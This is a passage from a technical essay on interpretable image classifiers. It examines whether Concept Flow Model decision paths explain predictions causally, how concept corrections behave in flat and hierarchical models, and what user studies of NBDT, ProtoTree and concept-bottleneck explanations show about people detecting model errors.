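The same test could show what the CFM's "Songbirds & Passerines" node responds to. Researchers could use species not in the dataset, including passerines of unusual shape and small perching birds from other orders. If the node responded to both, a name based on appearance would describe it better than a taxonomic one. They could test "Domesticated" with sheep and goats, which are domesticated, and wolves and zebras, which are not. If the node grouped wolves with dogs and zebras with horses, it would be sorting by body shape, and its name would be wrong even when the path ends at the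 right animal.

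## Whether a path can be read as the cause of a prediction

The last step of the bowling path lists "colored cue ball markings", although cue balls are used in billiards. A reader could easily conclude that the model answered "bowling" partly because it saw cue ball markings. This conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result for the bowling photograph |
|---|---|---|
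| The phrase's score affected the output | Change the score inside the model and recompute the output | Possibly true, depending on weights that Wang and Paschke don't print |
| The named property in the photograph produced the score | Change the photograph and recompute the score | False, because there are no cue ball markings to produce it |
| The property makes the activity bowling | No test of the model can settle this; it takes knowledge of the game | False |

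The score can therefore be a cause of the model's prediction even when the model has not detected cue ball markings. In that case, something else in the photograph, perhaps a coloured bowling ball or the indoor lighting, produced the score.

What makes something a member of a class is separate from what the model uses to predict that class. Ten-pin bowling would still require ten pins at the end of a lane if the model gave "ten-pin setup" a weight of zero. A weightlifting mat is a useful sign of a clean and jerk, but an athlete can do the lift on bare ground. Female painted buntings lack the blue head and red breast of the males but are still painted buntings.

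### The case for a causal reading

The best argument for reading a path causally comes from the CFM's equations. Each node computes its transition probabilities from its concept activations, weights and temperature. The weights and temperature are the same for every image, so two images can get different probabilities at a node only if their concept activations differ.

Koh and colleagues contrast concept bottlenecks with two designs that lack this property. One predicts the concepts and the class separately from the same image, so editing a concept has no effect on the class. The other predicts the class from the concepts and the image together. Editing a concept can then change the class, but the image also affects the prediction directly, so nobody can isolate the effect of one concept. In the CFM, the image does not affect the prediction directly.

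This guarantee covers the model's prediction, not the true label. Even if no phrase at a node describes the difference between two species, the CFM's prediction depends only on the scores.

Anyone who has the weights can calculate the exact effect of a score with the contribution formula, which multiplies the change in activation by the weight difference and divides by the temperature. At the last step of the bowling path, the model gave bowling a probability of 99.91%, so the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to any other child's is at least about 7.0. If a change of 0.05 in the score for cue ball markings worked against bowling, another activity could overtake it only if the weight difference divided by the temperature were at least 7.0 / 0.05 = 140. A smaller value would change the probability but not the answer, so a test should record the change in the ratio as well as whether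 the answer changes.

The test also needs a replacement score, and a sensible one would be the phrase's average score over photographs without cue balls. Zero would be a poor choice because CLIP's cosines are usually positive even for phrases that don't apply. If the average is itself about 0.16, the correction would change almost nothing.

### Scores that move together

The calculation starts from the scores, so it doesn't explain how CLIP's image encoder turns pixels into the image vector. This matters for questions about a changed scene, such as Knab and colleagues' example of what a room classifier would predict if the room were less bright. Lowering only the brightness score may not answer that question, because a darker photograph could also get different scores for the lamp and the sofa.

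The two tests can give opposite results. In the invented node that separates cats from dogs, "sensory whiskers" counted against the cat and "rounded facial whisker pads" counted for it. The table shows the effect of lowering one or both activations by 0.05.

| Change | Logarithm of cat-to-dog ratio | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Only "sensory whiskers" falls | 1.32 | 0.79 |
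| Both whisker phrases fall | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Lowering the single score makes the cat more probable, but editing the whiskers out of the photograph would probably lower both scores and make the cat less probable. Both results are correct, but a reader who wants to know whether whiskers helped the model recognise the cat needs the second, because that question is about the photograph.

The geometry of the phrases shows how unusual a change to one score can be. Suppose two phrase vectors have a cosine of c. To change one score by δ while holding the other fixed, the image vector has to move by roughly

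δ / √(1 − c²)

The CFM keeps two phrases at a node if their cosine is no higher than 0.9. At that limit, changing one phrase's score while holding the other's fixed moves the image vector 2.3 times as far as it would if the phrases were at right angles. Holding more phrases fixed can only increase the distance. The further the vector has to move, the less likely any real photograph is to have the resulting combination of scores.

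Wang and Paschke cite a 2024 model by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that learns how concepts vary together and uses this to adjust the other concepts when someone corrects one. In such a model, lowering one whisker score should lower the other too. The adjustment depends on which concepts usually occur together, so it can be wrong for an unusual image.

Even a correct account of every score on the path omits the competing branches, which can decide which class wins.

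### Correcting concepts in a flat model

Koh and colleagues introduced test-time corrections as a main feature of concept bottlenecks. When they simulated a person correcting some of the model's mistaken concepts, accuracy rose substantially above that of an ordinary network.

Such edits also yield explanations. In one of their examples, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it "did not think the joint space was too narrow". This explanation describes the effect of changing the model's estimate of the joint space, not the effect of changing the patient's knee.

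According to *Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrections to a model's predicted concepts should be meaningful only if those concepts match the true ones. The paper's jointly trained bird model got 3.1% of its concept predictions wrong, or about 3.5 of the 112 attributes per photograph. The paper cautions that a model can achieve high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the test images contain the same correlations as the training images. If the corrections come from labels that are the same for every bird of a species, correcting the wing colour also gives the model some information about which species the bird is.

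For the x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues compared an independently trained bottleneck with the same class predictor given the true values of all ten concepts, which amounts to a complete correction. The error fell from 0.44 to 0.16.

The results were different in models with only one concept. For six of the ten concepts, replacing the predicted value with the true one increased the error by between 0.01 and 0.05. For two it decreased the error, and for two it made no difference. The increases probably occurred because a predicted score can fall between the grades that radiologists use, and replacing it removes this leaked information, which helps to predict severity.

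The training method also affects which concepts a model relies on. Margeloiu and colleagues used a saliency method to estimate how much each concept influenced the predicted bird species, and compared the results with those for a predictor that received true concepts. R² (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. It was only 0.07 between the sequential and joint models. Two models with the same concepts can therefore have quite different causes for their predictions, so neither can be used to determine which attributes define a species.

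It is less clear which training method responds best to corrections. Margeloiu and colleagues favour independent training in their text, but according to the caption of the figure they rely on, the other two methods respond better.

### Corrections at two levels

In HiCEM, a model by Hill and colleagues, a person can correct both a general concept and its sub-concepts. If the model misses the onions in a kitchen scene and a person marks "contains onions" as present, HiCEM sets that concept's probability to 1 and also marks "contains vegetables" as present.

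If the person marks onions as absent, HiCEM sets their probability to 0, and the parent's formula does the rest. In the earlier example, onions had a probability of 0.9 and the parent had 0.8. If the next most likely vegetable has 0.1, removing the onions lowers the parent to

½ × (0.1 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.4

Under the published rule, marking a sub-concept as present also sets the other sub-concepts that imply the same parent to 0. This makes sense for handwritten digits, because a digit can't be both a 4 and a 5. But a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and marking onions as present sets carrots to 0 even when both are there.

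Hill and colleagues replaced predicted sub-concepts with their true values on five datasets, with three training runs each, and plotted the change in class accuracy. These corrections tended to raise accuracy, but for some sub-concepts they had no effect or lowered it very slightly. Hill and colleagues don't explain the exceptions, though the rule about siblings could account for some of them in the kitchen scenes.

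They also trained a control model with the same architecture but no sub-concept labels. The sub-concept scores below use the same measure of agreement with known concepts as before, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Sub-concept score, HiCEM | Sub-concept score, control | Class accuracy, HiCEM | Class accuracy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% | 93% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 87% | 88% |
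| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 74% | 77% |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% | 98% |
| Kitchen scenes | 0.88 | 0.75 | 65% | 64% |

The control was about as accurate as HiCEM, or slightly more so, but correcting its sub-concepts could lower its accuracy. Corrections are therefore a useful test of whether a model uses a score in the way its name suggests.

However, part of the difference may come from how the models were trained. During training, Hill and colleagues set each concept to its true value with a probability of 25%, so that the model would learn to respond to corrections. The control had no sub-concept labels, so its sub-concepts presumably weren't corrected during training. The CFM's published training doesn't include this step either.

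*Digging Deeper* extends corrections to deeper hierarchies, with similarly mixed results. Its model computes a parent's probability from the parent's own vectors instead of from its sub-concepts, so marking onions as absent would not automatically lower the probability of vegetables. Whether a correction affects the level above depends on the model's design.

### Correcting a node in a routed tree

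Corrections to a CFM would work differently, because its upper levels are groups of classes. Wang and Paschke don't report intervening on a single concept, but the effect of a correction can be worked out from the equations.

A person could fix the route itself by setting the correct child's transition probability to 1 and the others to 0. This would eliminate every class outside the chosen group. The path probability of each class inside the group would be divided by the old transition probability, so the ranking of those classes would stay the same.

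Correcting the route may achieve little for the parking meter that the model classified as a reel. If the parking meter class belongs to "Structures & Vehicles", the branch that received 30.76%, the correction would eliminate "reel" and multiply every path probability in the right group by 1 / 0.3076, or about 3.25. With equal class factors, the model would then predict "parking meter" only if that class already ranked first in its group.

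If the parking meter belongs to "Everyday Objects & Apparel", a person who confirmed this step would give the model true information but raise the path probability of the wrong answer, reel, from 68.69% to 99.21%.

Researchers could measure the value of such corrections on labelled test images by counting the errors in which the model chose a class from the wrong group but ranked the true class first within the right group. But this would test only how the classes are grouped, because a tree without concepts allows the same corrections.

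Correcting a concept is more informative. Changing the score for "fur texture" at the root shifts probability between animals and vehicles, but it can't change the ratio of the cat probability to the dog probability unless a lower node also contains the phrase. The phrase has the same activation wherever it appears, so a consistent correction would change that activation at every node that contains the phrase.

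Unlike HiCEM, the CFM doesn't pass information upwards. Confirming that a photograph shows ten pins is also good evidence that it shows a sport. But if "ten-pin setup" appears only at the sports node, correcting its score doesn't change the root, even if the root has wrongly given most of its probability to musical instruments. The tree would need a rule that also adjusts the nodes above a corrected concept. For a phrase as specific as "ten-pin setup", such a rule would come close to letting the person enter the class directly.

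### Evidence from the image

A correction inside the model can't show why a concept got its original score. Researchers have to examine or change the image to find that out.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to examine which parts of an image the concept scores depended on. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird. For "leg color", none of their three saliency methods highlighted the leg, whether they had trained the concepts independently or jointly with the species. They had chosen training images for which both models predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so a model may predict a concept correctly while using the wrong part of the image.

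A saliency map is only an estimate. Changing the image, as in Raman's locality tests, is more direct. Goyal and colleagues developed a related approach in 2019, which uses edited images to estimate the causal effect of a concept on a classifier. For each image, the researcher needs one version with the property and one without it, and everything else should stay the same. The effect is the average difference in the model's output:

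effect = average of [output with the property − output without it]

It is hard to change one feature of an image and keep everything else the same. For example, painting over a bird's red breast can leave a blurred patch, and a network may respond to the blur.

The kitchen scenes that Hill and colleagues generated would suit this test well. They saved the position of every object in each scene, along with the camera, lighting and materials, so a researcher could produce the same picture without the onions. All three recipes that list onions also list garlic, oil and spice, so a network could score "contains onions" partly by recognising garlic. Removing the onions while leaving the garlic would show how much of the score depends on each.

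For the bowling photograph, a researcher could make several versions:

- one with the bowling ball recoloured
- one with the pins removed
- one with a different background
- one with a real cue ball placed on the lane

If the score for "colored cue ball markings" fell when the ball changed colour, the colour would be at least part of the cause of the score. If the score fell just as much when the background changed, it might be measuring the presence of an indoor games hall. The version of the image with the cue ball would show whether CLIP responds to the named object at all.

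The same edits would let a researcher trace the photograph's effect on the prediction. After removing the pins from the photograph, the researcher could use the contribution formula to calculate how much of the effect on "bowling" passed through "ten-pin setup" and how much through phrases about other things. If most of it passed through "rider's legs bent at knees", the pins would be a cause of the prediction, but the listed concepts would be a wrong description of how the pins affected it.

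### Causal graphs and class trees

A causal graph connects variables with arrows from causes to their effects. Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling is strongly correlated with arthritis but doesn't cause it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

A concept bottleneck can still use swelling to predict arthritis. If a doctor examines the knee and corrects the swelling score from "no" to "yes", the model should raise its arthritis grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis. The doctor is reporting an observation, and the correction changes a number inside the model but nothing in the knee. Better accuracy after such corrections is therefore not evidence that the concepts cause the condition.

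Other researchers try to represent causal relations explicitly. Wang and Paschke cite a 2024 model by Dominici and colleagues that learns a causal graph over the concepts. The model supports interventions on this graph and questions about what would have happened if a concept had been different. To answer the question about induced swelling correctly, the graph needs an arrow from arthritis to swelling, not the reverse. Data that show only how often the two occur together fit either direction, so choosing one requires further assumptions, background knowledge or experiments. Even with a correct graph, the concept scores can be wrong, for example if the swelling score depends on the x-ray machine.

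A branch in a class tree means that one class includes another, even though the tree looks similar to a causal graph. Being an animal doesn't cause something to be a cat. Cats are animals by definition, so nobody could make a cat stop being an animal and then observe whether it was still a cat. The tree also gives each class a single parent, whereas an effect in a causal graph can have several causes.

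The steps of a path don't cause one another inside the CFM either. Every node receives the same image vector, and no node receives another node's result. If someone changed the root's weights so that it classified the cat as a vehicle, the lower nodes would still give "domesticated" and "cat" the same transition probabilities as before, though the product along the path would change. It is therefore wrong to say that the model looked for whisker pads because it had recognised an animal.

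## Studies of how people use decision paths

A person who misreads how a path works might still use it to catch the model's mistakes. Wang and Paschke present the CFM's paths as a tool for systematic auditing, but they report no study with people, so the evidence has to come from studies of related models. Some of these studies asked people which explanation they preferred. Others measured trust, meaning how often people accepted the model's answer, or performance, meaning how often they judged correctly. Trust is useful only if people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

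### Finding NBDT's mistakes

Wan and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about models for CIFAR-10. They report the number of responses but not the number of people. Each question in the first survey showed three images, and people had to pick the one the model had misclassified. Some saw a saliency map and class probabilities for each image. Others saw NBDT's path with its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%) → Mammal (95%)", without the last step, which would have revealed the predicted class.

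| Explanation | Correct responses out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 87 | 14.5% |
| NBDT path | 237 | 39.5% |
| Guessing | about 200 | 33.3% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that people recognised mistakes nearly three times better with the path than with saliency maps. But people shown the path did only about six percentage points better than guessing, and most of the gap exists because people shown saliency maps did much worse than guessing. Wan and colleagues call the task nearly impossible with saliency maps, because a map usually highlights the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong. That would explain a score near 200, which is about what guessing would give, but not a score of 87. Something in the saliency version must have drawn people towards the correctly classified images.

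The survey also put the path at a disadvantage because people didn't see the last step, where about 37% of NBDT's errors occur. If the same share of the survey's errors occurred there and people guessed on those questions, they would have gotten about 74 of 222 right. That would leave 163 correct responses out of 378, or 43%, for errors in the steps they saw.

It is unclear whether the node names or the percentages helped. People could spot an error from the name alone, as when "Animal" appears next to a photograph of a truck. But they could also choose the path with the lowest percentage, which would work just as well if the nodes were called "Group 1" and "Group 2". The names help only if people can recognise the object themselves, which is easy for trucks but not for 200 species of birds.

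### Relying on NBDT for blurred images

In the second survey, Wan and colleagues made people depend on the models by reducing CIFAR-10 images to a quarter of their resolution. Without help, people classified the images correctly in 163 of 600 responses (27.2%). Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

People then saw the blurred image with two predictions, one from an ordinary network with a saliency map and one from NBDT with its decision path. The two predictions always differed. NBDT was right for 30% of the images, the ordinary network for another 30%, and neither for the remaining 40%. This time 255 of 600 responses were correct (42.5%).

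Seeing the two predicted classes would make the task easier even without explanations, so the 15-point improvement isn't evidence that the explanations helped. Testing a group that saw only the predicted classes would have separated these effects.

People agreed with NBDT in 312 responses (52%) and with the ordinary network in 167 (28%), which Wan and colleagues describe as an improvement in trust. The path made NBDT's answers more persuasive, but both models were right for only 30% of the images. If each image appeared equally often, NBDT was right in 180 responses, so people agreed with a wrong answer in at least 132 of the 312 responses.

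In the third survey, people saw images that both models classified the same way and chose which "expert" to trust: the one with the saliency map, the one with the path, or neither. Of the 374 people who chose one of the two, 65.9% chose the path. The share was higher, at 73.5%, for misclassified images, where both experts were wrong and "neither" would have been the safest choice. These percentages leave out everyone who chose "neither", so they measure which explanation people preferred, not how many people trusted a wrong answer.

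### Judging ProtoTree's steps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoTree and three other methods. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with prototypes, as ProtoTree does, but has no tree. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps of the important parts of an image. Each of its 19 studies had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning. The comparison below used photographs of 200 bird species, with the species names hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

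In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the distinction task, they tried to pick the correct prediction from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers only images the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four |
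|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With ProtoTree, people accepted 62.8% of wrong predictions, almost the same rate as for correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. However, they had no group without explanations. They argue, correctly, that such a group would have had nothing to go on, since the species names were hidden, but it would still have shown how often people accept an answer by default. The result therefore shows that ProtoTree's explanations didn't help people reject wrong answers, but not that the explanations caused people to accept them.

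The distinction task was different for ProtoTree because people in pilot studies found its full path of up to ten decisions overwhelming. Kim and colleagues instead showed participants the model's decisions up to the last two nodes, and asked whether the prototype at each of those two nodes was present. The two answers led to one of four species. A score of 33.8% corresponds to getting each decision right about 58% of the time, if the decisions were equally hard and independent. With the other methods, participants compared four complete explanations, so the change in task may explain some of the difference in scores.

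People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, describes an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look quite different to a person. If most of the rated matches had scores in such a narrow range, the correlation would be low even if people broadly agreed with the model. But giving such high scores to poor matches would itself be a problem.

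Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so difficulty with decision trees in general doesn't explain these results. People could follow a path but couldn't tell whether its steps were right for the photograph. Kim and colleagues also ran a version of the agreement task in which people chose the first step of the path that they disagreed with. These participants judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

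ProtoTree's use of absent prototypes may add to the difficulty, because people may not classify this way, as *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) notes. Saying whether a bird lacks anything similar to a patch from another photograph is harder than pointing to a red breast.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether people can identify a class from its prototypes. Fifteen users saw the prototypes for one of 30 ImageNet classes and had to name the class. They succeeded 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the 30 classes. Many prototypes on a ProtoTree path come from other classes, and the early ones are often too general to identify any class. This is partly unavoidable in a tree. For example, the CFM's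 path to "bowling" includes phrases about soccer and riding.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the HIVE studies for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely, and for hiding the model's activation values. The first criticism applies more to the similarity ratings than to the choice among four species. Hiding the activation values could matter for any task, because people can tell from a low value that a match is weak.

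### Ratings of hierarchical concepts

The studies of HIL-CBM and HiCEM used named concepts, which are closer to the CFM's, but neither tested whether people could find errors.

Xie and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The study compared HIL-CBM's explanations at two levels with those of the flat Label-Free CBM on 35 random ImageNet images. Participants rated each explanation from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal") on two questions.

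| Question | Label-Free CBM | HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it help you understand why the model chose the true class? | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| How far do you agree that the explanation is accurate? | 2.84 | 3.38 |

For the first question, 50.5% of the ratings for HIL-CBM were "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 33.6% for the flat model. People clearly preferred the two-level explanations, but these also contain more information. Comparing HIL-CBM with a flat model that lists as many concepts and also gives the general category would show whether the hierarchy itself caused the preference.

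For the second question, raters could judge only whether the concepts suited the image and the class. They couldn't check what the model computed, so the question can't measure faithfulness. Each model's average scores on the two questions are almost identical, which suggests that raters gave much the same overall impression both times.

The first question is also worded as if the model predicted the true class. HIL-CBM is about 75% accurate on ImageNet, so a random sample of 35 images would include around nine errors. Xie and colleagues don't report separate ratings for errors, where high ratings would have been a warning sign.

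They give examples of debugging, including a bell tower that the model classified as a church because of the concept "a bell". They argue that no single number can capture how much a hierarchy helps with debugging, and leave a standardised test to future research. Still, counting how many errors people find with and without the general level would be a reasonable start.

Hill and colleagues tested the names and labels of the sub-concepts their method discovered on ImageNet. An automatic procedure based on CLIP chose each name from 20,000 common English words. The 20 participants were unpaid volunteers, mainly students and colleagues from universities, along with the researchers' friends and family. Each participant answered up to 100 questions.

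| Question | Discovered sub-concepts | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sub-concept an example of its parent concept? | 67.9% | 4.0% (random words) |
| Does the image show the sub-concept? | 54.8% | 0.9% (random images) |

The first result includes answers that the two concepts "are the same", which made up 7.3% of responses. A sub-concept identical to its parent adds nothing to a hierarchy, so the 60.6% figure is more relevant.

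The discovered sub-concepts did far better than the controls, but the controls were very easy to beat, because a random word is almost never an example of "vehicle" and a random photograph almost never shows a ship. Photographs of other vehicles would have been a harder test of the label "ships". People also said that 38.7% of the labelled images did not show the named sub-concept.

These results concern the quality of the names and labels, not preference, trust or performance. Someone who agrees that "ships" belongs under "vehicle" may still be unable to use that grouping to catch a wrong prediction. Hill and colleagues suggest studying how finer corrections affect the mental effort of using the model.

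### Where the results agree and clash

In both the NBDT and ProtoTree studies, people using paths did only slightly better than guessing. They beat chance by about 6 points when they looked for NBDT's error among three images, and by about 9 points when they chose among four species with ProtoTree. People in both studies also accepted many wrong answers. Wan and colleagues count this acceptance as a success for the explanation, while Kim and colleagues count it as a danger. Kim and colleagues' view is more convincing for anyone who wants to use a path to check a model.

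Studies comparing trees with maps of important pixels got conflicting results. NBDT's paths did much better than saliency maps, but GradCAM did much better than ProtoTree. This could be because NBDT's paths had words and probabilities and described everyday objects, while ProtoTree's had image patches from birds that most participants couldn't identify. A CFM path for a bird would have words and probabilities like NBDT's, but an unfamiliar subject like ProtoTree's.

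People also said they would give up accuracy for explanations, even though the explanations hadn't reliably helped them find errors. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one they had just used. The average answer across all the methods was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars.

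They also overestimated how well they understood the methods. On average, they rated their understanding 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but 3.5 after seeing their scores. HIL-CBM's higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that people would catch more of its mistakes.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates what the concepts add to a path. To find out, researchers could take a fixed set of CFM predictions, half of them wrong, and show the same route, node names and probabilities each time. Only the concepts would differ:

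- the concepts that contributed most to the decision at each node
- random concepts
- no concepts

Each participant would see an image in only one version and judge whether the prediction was correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that people accept 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones without concepts, and 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones with the true concepts. They trust the predictions more with the concepts, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they instead accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with the concepts, the gap would be 40 points, and the concepts would have helped them tell the two apart.

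If random concepts raised acceptance as much as true ones, people would be persuaded by the presence of a description, whatever it said. But phrases like "river bright stone" are so obviously out of place that people might reject them at once. A stricter control would use the concepts listed for a different image at the same node. People shown a painted bunting would then see phrases that the model had listed for another bird, and would have to notice that the phrases didn't fit.

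The random concepts should replace only the phrases shown to people. A CFM trained on random concepts would make different predictions, so any change in people's answers could come from the predictions instead of the explanations.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants tried to learn to predict a model's decisions from its explanations, while a control group saw no explanations. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) and *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants first judged the AI's decision, then saw its concepts and rated its performance on a scale. Neither experiment used a tree. For the CFM, researchers could ask participants whether the prediction is correct before and after showing them the concepts, and count how often they switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

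The choice of participants also matters. People can judge photographs of everyday objects themselves and ignore the path. They need the path more when the photographs show birds, but they may not know what wing coverts are. Kim and colleagues would ideally test a bird model with bird experts, the people who might use it.

Such a study would need more responses than most of those above. A standard calculation gives about 350 independent judgements of wrong predictions for each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 70%. Several answers from the same person count for less than the same number from different people. The cost would still be modest for a general audience, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 participants.
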